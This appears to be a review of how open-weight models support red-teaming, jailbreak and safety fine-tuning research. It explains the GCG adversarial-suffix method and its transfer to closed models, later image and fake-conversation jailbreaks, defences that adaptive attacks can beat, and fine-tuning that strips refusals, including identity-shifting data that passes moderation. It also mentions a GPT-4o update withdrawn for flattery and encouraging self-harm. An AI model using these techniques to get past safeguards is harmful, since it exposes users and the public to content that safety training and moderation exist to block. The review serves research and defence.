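# Contributions of open-weight models to red-teaming, safety fine-tuning and jailbreak research

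## What downloadable weights let a safety researcher do

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, stay on servers that the developer or a business partner controls. Outsiders can use them only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back.

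Developers of both open-weight and closed models usually give them safety fine-tuning, further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave safely. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Often the aim is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers have built many such attacks on open-weight models and then tried them on closed ones. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer is a large part of why research on open-weight models might matter to a company that publishes no weights.

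### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this computation. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a particular text, so they change with each prompt.

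Training sets the weights by measuring error. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, the usual measure is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient of $L$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the error would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Training nudges every weight downhill and repeats the step over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning resumes the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To train refusals, developers use examples in which a refusal follows a dangerous request, or they let the model produce several answers and reinforce the ones that graders prefer. Either way the training shifts the probabilities of certain answers. It adds no lock, and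 a model that declines to explain something may still hold the knowledge in its weights.

Gradients are also very useful for finding jailbreaks. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, choose an answer that the model should refuse to give, and calculate which changes to the prompt would make that answer more likely. Because tokens are discrete, the calculation only estimates the effect of each change, but it does so for every position in the prompt at once. An attacker who can only send prompts has to find these changes by trial and error.

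### The model and the service around it

People who use ChatGPT or Claude interact with safety systems as well as a model. In the safety documentation for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes systems that scan certain conversations and block unsafe output in real time, and others that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, programs that run alongside the conversation and sort text into harmful and harmless. When a classifier flags text as harmful, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer.

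A company that runs the service can also close accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, because other people have copies on their own machines. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them switched off.

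An attack on a downloaded model faces only the defenses the model learned in training. If the attack succeeds, it shows a weakness in that training, but not whether the same attack would get past a commercial service's filters. When an attack on a commercial service fails, the tester often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, raise the same problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where safeguards around a deployed model can hide what the model is able to do.

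### Which operations need the weights

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into levels. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and examines outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as output token probabilities, or permission to fine-tune the model on the tester's own data. With white-box access, the tester can read and change activations, compute gradients, and train the model towards any objective the tester chooses. Downloading the weights gives white-box access to the model, but not to the data and code used to produce it.

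Prompts alone are enough to score a model on a benchmark or to compare how often it refuses, and people have found many serious jailbreaks that way. But sampling cannot cover the space of possible inputs efficiently, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester thought of. Activations permit another sort of experiment. A researcher can record the internal state on harmful and on harmless requests, look for a consistent difference, then alter that difference in mid-computation and see whether the refusal disappears. That tests a cause inside the model, which prompting can only hint at. Unrestricted retraining, for its part, is the direct way to find out whether a safeguard survives an adversary who retrains the model. (It is also how people strip safeguards out, often at little cost.)

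These operations do not inherently require downloaded weights, since the developer of a closed model could let outsiders compute gradients on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of arrangement, but such arrangements remain rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the leading systems as dependent on the developer's discretion, with grey-box and white-box access highly limited, although government institutes in the United States and Britain and the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research have had deeper access in particular cases. Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

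Contracts add a further restriction. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models and found that six have terms that either forbid benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. A university group that downloads Llama must still follow its licence, but it can run tests whenever it wants and for as long as it needs.

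### Replication on a frozen version

A downloaded model also stays fixed, so anyone who keeps the file can rerun an experiment on the same weights years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) treats this as a condition for reliable comparison between models. Closed models often don't meet it. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) extracted the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% relied on at least one version that the provider had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so readers might not know which version was used even if they still have access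 to it.

The model behind an API name can also change. Abraham and Bucknall traced one DeepSeek API name, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. This is a serious problem for jailbreak research, because if an attack works less often in March than it did in January, the company may have added a new filter or the name may now refer to a different model.

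Open weights make experiments repeatable only for researchers who control how the model runs. Numerical precision can affect a model's behaviour, and hosts don't always disclose it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI stated the precision at which it served gpt-oss-120b, while another hosting company, Groq, did not disclose the precision it used for the same weights. Even with fixed weights, nobody can repeat the model's training without the data and code, so a researcher can replicate an attack on a refusal but not the training that produced the refusal.

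### The CSET study of published research

Lists of the benefits of open weights are easier to find than counts of what researchers do with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability research, replication and more realistic red-teaming, among many other benefits. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, releases open-weight models itself. The most careful count is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), for which Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles read papers by hand at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

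Researchers chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), and searched a large database for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, about 550 in total. Of these, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 without duplicates). They counted a use only if a passage in the paper documented it. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that named closed models and found 137 that used one (135 without duplicates).

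They identified eight kinds of use in these papers. The shares below are percentages of the 258 papers and add up to more than 100% because many papers fall under more than one kind.

| Use | What the researchers do | Share | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or field | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Analyse weights, activations or architecture | 27% | Mostly |
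| Compression | Shrink a model so that it runs more cheaply | 27% | Yes |
| Modification | Alter a model in some other way, for example by editing layers | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Extend general knowledge with large amounts of text | about 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merge models or join text to images | about 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how models run on particular chips | 1% | Yes |
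| Prompting | Send inputs and study outputs | not counted | No |

The two "mostly" entries reflect what closed developers sell. As of June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted up to 512 megabytes of data, though customers could ask for more. It offered three training methods and a few settings, and it reported error and accuracy during training but showed nothing of the model's internals. OpenAI had cut the data limit from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes during the study, which shows the risk of relying on another organization's product for research.

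Among the closed-model papers, all 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the models. Miller and colleagues included the other eight, which fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, after searching specifically for such examples. The contrast with open-model research is real, but the study's design exaggerates it somewhat because they discarded papers that only prompted an open model. The 258 papers therefore show the range of uses for weights, but not how common those uses are in open-model research generally.

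Some of the papers bear directly on safety. In one, researchers used a model's internals to craft images that controlled its output, with a success rate above 80%, and one version of the attack broke the model's safety guardrails. In another, a group in Singapore found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to safe behaviour and edited them to resist jailbreaks. Neither project would have been possible through an ordinary API. But Miller and colleagues classified how researchers handled a model and deliberately left aside why, so a paper that fine-tuned Llama 2 on mathematics problems counts the same as one that probed its refusals. The study therefore supports the claim that weights widen the range of possible experiments, but it does not measure how many of those experiments concerned safety or whether any of them made a system safer.

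The sample has other limits, most of which Miller and colleagues state themselves. Searching by model name misses papers that used a model without naming it up front. Ranking by citations favours older work, and GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, accounts for 49 of the 258 papers. The sample includes nothing published after 2024. Model size also makes it harder to draw conclusions about frontier systems. In the much larger and more recent collection of Dong and colleagues, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. A mechanism found at that size may not exist in a much larger model, and without the larger model's weights, an outsider can only test for the mechanism's effects on behaviour.

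### Why credit is hard to assign

Suppose a university group finds a jailbreak on an open-weight model, shows that it also works on a closed one, and notifies the developer. Two months later, the jailbreak no longer works on the closed model. The research may well have led to a patch, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm. The developer could have retrained the model, adjusted a classifier, changed the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, or replaced the model for commercial reasons, and these changes look much alike from outside. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine companies they studied flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and even a note that flags a change may omit the reason for it.

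In software security, disclosure programmes and public advisories often record who found what. Jailbreaks mostly fall outside that system. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the vulnerability policies of 264 AI vendors. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted them as eligible reports. Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some model problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". Some companies, including Google, take jailbreak reports through a separate channel. A researcher can therefore influence a product without leaving a public record.

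The difficulty of fixing models also weakens a familiar argument for openness, that with enough people reading the code somebody will catch every bug. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that the comparison with software fails because models are harder to repair. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines and sending out an update. Fine-tuning a flaw out of a language model is unreliable and sometimes only hides the flaw better, and no update reaches the copies people have already downloaded. Zingg and colleagues add that attacks built with white-box access are often stronger than black-box ones and sometimes transfer to other models. Opening the weights will probably help people find more flaws, but defenders benefit only if somebody can act on the findings. Closed developers are better placed to do so, since they can at least put a filter in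 front of a model they cannot repair.

Even without open weights, engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have used white-box access to their own models to make many of the same discoveries, though perhaps without publishing them. Outsiders might have found similar jailbreaks by prompting. The case for crediting open weights is strongest when the method needs gradients or activations, the researchers had no other way to get them, and a developer of closed models later named the work or adopted the technique. If the only evidence is that a more resistant model appeared some months after an attack, the research could have played a part, but the timing doesn't establish that it did.

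## Adversarial suffixes built on Vicuna and tried on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

The best-known case of an attack moving from open-weight models to closed ones dates from July 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of small open models to compute strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. Some of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights they had never seen. Researchers call such a string an adversarial suffix, because the attacker adds it to the end of a request. The open model used to build it is a surrogate model.

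The discovery was partly accidental. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the group had been attacking an open chatbot from Meta when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models and chatbots," said Matt Fredrikson, one of the group's two professors.

### Earlier work on GPT-2

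The basic technique was already four years old. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that would push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they were added to. Adding three odd words to the start of film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. They also found a six-token sequence that made the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same sequence worked about as well on the 345-million-parameter version, at 58%.

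That was a mild test of transfer, since the two models were closely related. Wallace and colleagues also noticed that their sequences overfitted, exploiting quirks of the model used to build them. In most of their reading-comprehension tests, building a sequence on two models at once made it work better on a third. Zou and colleagues later relied on the same technique.

Unlike GPT-2, the chat models of 2023 had safety fine-tuning that an attack had to overcome. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about half of a set of three-token prompts, built on GPT-2 to produce toxic text, also worked on OpenAI's closed model davinci-002. But automatic search had mostly failed against models trained to refuse. Another 2023 paper, which Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Zou's team also worked on, had stated this explicitly.

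### An affirmative opening as the target

To search automatically, an attacker needs a number that falls as the attack improves. Zou and colleagues based theirs on the first few words of the reply, because a model that starts by agreeing to a request often goes on to answer it. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand knew this and told the model to start with "Sure".

Write $q$ for the harmful request, $s$ for the suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of an opening that agrees and restates the request. The attacker looks for the suffix that minimises

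$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid q, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This is the training loss with the roles reversed, since the weights stay fixed and part of the text moves.

Suppose the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole opening has a probability of about 0.001, and the loss is 6.9. If a better suffix raises each token's probability to 0.95, the opening's probability rises to about 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.5. The model will now usually start by agreeing. The rest of its reply may or may not be harmful, because the formula scores only the opening.

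Zou and colleagues aimed for an opening that restates the request, and they explain why they rejected two obvious alternatives. Targeting a complete harmful answer means picking one wording out of many acceptable ones, and the resulting suffix would suit only one request. Targeting only the first token lets a suffix succeed by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. An opening that restates the request keeps the model on the topic.

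### How gradients guide the search

Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't adjust a suffix by small amounts the way training adjusts a weight. A ten-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 320,000 possible single-token changes, and trying them all would mean running the model that many times for each step.

Weights provide a shortcut. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $e_i$ at position $i$ gives an estimate of what would happen if some other token, with embedding $e_v$, took that position:

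$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) - \mathcal{L}(e_i) \approx \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v - e_i)$$

One gradient calculation estimates how replacing the token at each position with any other token in the vocabulary would change the loss. These estimates are crude because the gradient describes the loss only near the current token's embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away. Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlist, keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process.

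GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position and then considers replacements there. GCG considers replacements at all positions together, which made a surprisingly large difference. In one test, the attacker had to make the model output an exact harmful string. With the same number of model runs per step, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of strings on Vicuna 7B and 3% on Llama 2 Chat 7B, while GCG succeeded for 88% and 57%.

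For these tests, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, which they call behaviours. The attack success rate on the behaviours is the share that the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out. To find a suffix that works on many requests, they searched for one that lowered the total loss over 25 behaviours. The suffix built on Llama 2 Chat succeeded 84% of the time against that model on 100 behaviours not used in the search.

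### Results on closed models

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues built three suffixes. They built two using the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, a chatbot that academic researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The third also used two sizes of Guanaco, another fine-tuned LLaMA. These models divide text into the same tokens, so the team could add their gradients together. They then tried the suffixes with 388 new behaviours on the closed models, which they had not used in the search.

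| Percentage of 388 behaviours | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best single suffix | 47.4 | 34.5 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

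(PaLM 2 was Google's model at the time, and "Claude 1" here is Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper version.)

The ensemble figures, which people usually quote, count a behaviour as broken if any of four attempts succeeded: the three suffixes separately, or all three joined together. This is a reasonable measure of exposure, since a real attacker can also try again, but it overstates how reliable any one suffix was. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. PaLM 2 therefore had up to 32 chances to fail on each behaviour, so its 66.0% isn't comparable with GPT-4's 46.9%.

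Joining the suffixes into one string raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 but lowered it against GPT-4. GPT-4 more often replied to the longer string with requests for clarification, so some of its apparent resistance was a failure to interpret the prompt. In the run that used all four surrogates, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates kept falling slowly. Wallace and colleagues had seen the same overfitting.

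When the attack failed against GPT-3.5, one member of the team spent up to 30 seconds manually rewording each request, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Claude 2 complied in at least one case after a preparatory word game. Screening by Anthropic's service may also partly explain its low score. Zou and colleagues saw signs that the Claude website, though not the API, screened messages before the model answered.

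### Whether Vicuna's training data helped

The suffixes worked most often on GPT-3.5, less often on GPT-4 and almost never on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned against concluding that newer models were safer, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and was therefore a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. On this view, GPT-3.5 did badly partly because attackers had a good imitation of it, and Claude did well because they had no imitation of Claude.

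They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates rose. They also reported a result from a comparison close to this test. Among suffixes built on different surrogates, those built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. The result is inconclusive because an average can't show whether success improved on Claude itself, but it makes it less likely that imitating ChatGPT in particular was the main factor.

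Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT probably explains part of why the attack worked better on GPT-3.5 than on the other models, but it can't explain why the attack transferred to PaLM 2 and Claude 1, which Vicuna did not imitate. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

### A broader test on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) put the earlier paper's claim of universality to a harder test in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used GCG to build new suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each combination, which showed how much the outcome depended on luck.

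Meade and colleagues also changed the scoring. By their account, the original study judged success by checking replies for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a harmless, rambling reply could count as a jailbreak. They instead used Llama Guard, an open model trained to detect harmful content, to classify the replies. They reported the gain in success rate from adding the suffix, and counted any negative gain as zero. Many AdvBench requests resemble one another, and 25 contain the word "bomb", so the 388 test behaviours are less varied than one might expect from their number. Meade and colleagues used a more diverse subset of 50.

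The suffixes transferred to some models but not others. Those built on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco's 7-billion-parameter version, and two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. The mean gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes built on one size of Llama 2 didn't even work on the other size. Transfer was this limited even though Meade and colleagues gave the attack an advantage by measuring it on the same requests they had used to build the suffixes.

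The models that were easiest to break had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on answers from Llama 2 Chat. The resulting model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search. It had learned Llama 2 Chat's refusals without its resistance to attack. Vicuna was trained by a broadly similar kind of imitation, so a suffix that breaks it has passed a fairly easy test.

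Meade and colleagues don't regard their results as contradicting the earlier paper. They reproduced part of it, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave these closed-model results little weight because OpenAI might have patched the models or added filters without telling anyone. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that work across models, but leave open that such suffixes exist. They limited each search to 24 hours, and some searches on Llama 2 never found a suffix that worked even on that model.

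Later searches have done better against Llama 2. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TAO-Attack* that GCG succeeds on 54% of AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, while their own method and another recent one reach 100%. They trace many of GCG's failures to its objective, because a model may produce the required opening and then refuse, or give an answer that only looks harmful, such as a program with an alarming name that does nothing dangerous. They added a penalty for refusals that follow the opening, then a second penalty for these harmless answers. Much of Llama 2's apparent robustness in 2024 therefore came from the limits of the search. These success rates don't measure transfer to other models, but Xu and colleagues report that their suffixes transfer more effectively than earlier ones.

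### Disclosure and early defences

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the full method and code. They argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones had appeared before, and that any determined team could develop it. They judged that publication would add little harm for the time being because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They were more worried about later systems that would act on their own.

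A company can block a known string by matching the text or by training the model to refuse when it appears. On their project page, Zou and colleagues expected some of the exact strings they had shown to stop working for this reason. But the method could produce practically unlimited new ones, so an attacker could keep using it after the published strings were blocked. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that the field had no "convincing way to stop this". The method required computing hardware and some skill, which copying a handwritten jailbreak from a forum does not.

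The suffixes had one conspicuous weakness, which was that they looked like gibberish. Several early defences exploited this by measuring how improbable a prompt is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

One early defence was to reject prompts whose perplexity exceeded some threshold. If a language model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of about 1 in 30, the sentence's perplexity is about 30, while a string of unrelated fragments might score in the thousands. Any small open model can compute the score. Another early defence altered random characters in the prompt before passing it to the model, because many suffixes stop working when a few characters change.

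Both defences work against the attack as first published, but they may fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker can optimise for fluency as well, or use a method that produces readable prose from the start, as AutoDAN did in 2024. A perplexity filter won't catch a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences. Zou and colleagues expected adaptive attacks of some kind, noting that detectors for doctored images had failed one after another because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. Later work on circuit breakers tried to train models to withstand suffixes, which targets the model's behaviour instead of the look of the prompt.

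GCG's clearest contribution to defence was as a test, because a model that refuses every plain request in a benchmark may still fail when someone runs a search against it, as Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama 2 did. An outsider could not have run that search without the model's weights.

### Transfer in 2026

Recent evidence is mixed on whether attacks built on open models still work against the best closed ones. Two 2026 studies tested GPT-5 and got nearly opposite results.

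*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that accept images as well as text. Images suit gradient methods because an attacker can adjust each pixel slightly and needs no shortlist of tokens, but the resulting images tend to fit the surrogate model too closely. The paper's attack, UltraBreak, was designed to prevent this. While building the image on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers repeatedly rotated, moved and resized it, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Only patterns that survived this treatment could help the attack, and some came to resemble letters. The researchers also relaxed the target, rewarding replies close in meaning to the desired opening as well as exact matches.

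This worked well on other open models. On AdvBench, the average success rate on five models not used in the search rose from 6% to 52%. On smaller closed models, the rate rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. On GPT-5, however, it went from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. The percentages are all even, which would fit a set of 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 may be a single request. The high rates without any attack also suggest that these models are willing to answer some of the requests.

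The second study, *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), has one open model write fictitious conversations that lead up to a harmful request and in which the assistant already seems to be cooperating. The target receives the whole conversation at once. A judge model scores the target's answer from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a detailed harmful guide, and the best conversations serve as examples for the next round. This evolutionary search uses no gradients.

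The search reached a score of at least 4 on 90% of 50 requests on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then sent 40 conversations that had scored 5, unchanged, to five closed models. The table compares their results with those for UltraBreak. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges.

| Study and surrogate | Closed model | Without attack | With attack |
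|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2-VL 7B | GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| | GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o mini | not given | 90% |
| | GPT-5 | not given | 70% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 70% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 17.5% |
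| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not given | 15% |

The higher figures call for some caution because the 40 conversations were the most successful ones against the surrogate. The rates therefore describe how well a selected set transfers, not how often a fresh attempt would succeed. The study has no baseline for the closed models. gpt-oss-120b was both the surrogate and the judge, so the search may have favoured answers that it scores too highly. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues acknowledge possible judge bias and leave checks by humans or by several judges to future work. If only replies with the top score of 5 count, the rate on GPT-5 drops from 70% to 17.5%. Even so, the gap between this study and UltraBreak looks too large for scoring differences alone to explain.

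One likely reason is the form of the attack. A pattern of pixels exploits the internal arithmetic of a particular model, which another model may do differently. A misleading conversation exploits the tendency, learned by most chat models, to stay consistent with the earlier dialogue. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues put the same material into a single message, average success on their four open targets fell from 97.5% to 73.5%.

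The choice of surrogate also matters. Cui and colleagues found that larger surrogates generally produced images that transferred better, and they attribute the poor result on GPT-5 to the gap in size. The conversational attacks show a similar pattern. 2% of those developed on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on gpt-oss-120b, whereas 70% of those developed on gpt-oss-120b worked on the Qwen model. But size can't explain everything, since attacks developed on a 70-billion-parameter Llama worked only 8% of the time on the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. How hard the surrogate is to break seems to matter more, because an attack that gets past strong safety training is more likely to work on other models. If so, every release of a well-defended open model also gives red teams and attackers a better target to practice on.

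A relationship between the models may also matter, as it may have with Vicuna. OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, and could have trained them all to refuse in similar ways. But Gemini 3 Flash has no such connection and was just as vulnerable as GPT-5, so the relationship is at most a contributing factor. Claude did best in both studies of language attacks that compared it with rivals, in 2023 and 2026. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training, but they saw only the replies, and a filter in front of the model could have produced some of the refusals.

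Open weights served a different purpose in this study than in 2023. GCG needs gradients to run, but the conversational search needs only the target's replies, so in principle an attacker could use it directly on a commercial API. The search made up to 100 attempts per request, and within the first ten it had succeeded on only 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. Dozens of failed attempts at dangerous requests might get an account closed. On a downloaded model, those attempts cost little and nobody else sees them, and the attacker can then try only the successful attacks on the closed service. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues published their search code but withheld the full collection of successful conversations, which they say they share only with the affected companies.

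## Fine-tuning that removes safety training, from Llama 2 to commercial services

GCG and similar attacks search for a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, without changing its weights. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights until the model stops refusing, so the attacker can then make harmful requests in plain words. Anyone with a downloaded model can do this. From August 2023, OpenAI also let paying customers fine-tune its closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it ran the training and kept the tuned weights on its own servers.

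In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the same fine-tuning attacks on the open-weight 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and the commercial GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model directly, so the attacks did not rely on transfer from one model to the other.

### Harmful, disguised and harmless training data

To measure the damage, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data.

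The researchers tried three kinds of data. The first was openly harmful and consisted of 10 to 100 dangerous requests, each paired with an answer that complied. Training on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for it. On Llama 2, the ten-example attack updated the weights only five times.

The second kind was made to look harmless, to show what an attacker could do if OpenAI got better at spotting harmful training data. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the assistant adopts a new, wholly obedient identity and carries out innocent requests. Nothing in them was toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged them. The researchers then addressed the model by its new identity when making harmful test requests. This role-play alone had no effect on the original models, but after the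 training, the models complied with most of the requests.

The third kind was data that an ordinary customer might use. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection for questions about images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 Chat, before | Llama 2 Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
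| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest rate) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

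Ten examples can't teach a model to help with 11 kinds of wrongdoing. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, draws the natural conclusion that the training mostly removed a restraint and exposed abilities the model already had. (Narrow training can also produce broad misbehaviour of other kinds, which is a separate finding.)

Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets weakened safety less, but this effect matters more for honest customers. A company that tunes a model into a tutor for schoolchildren may assume that the original refusals are still there. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training while learning something else, or training purely for helpfulness may conflict with it. More aggressive training settings generally made the loss worse. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among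 the categories where safety weakened most.

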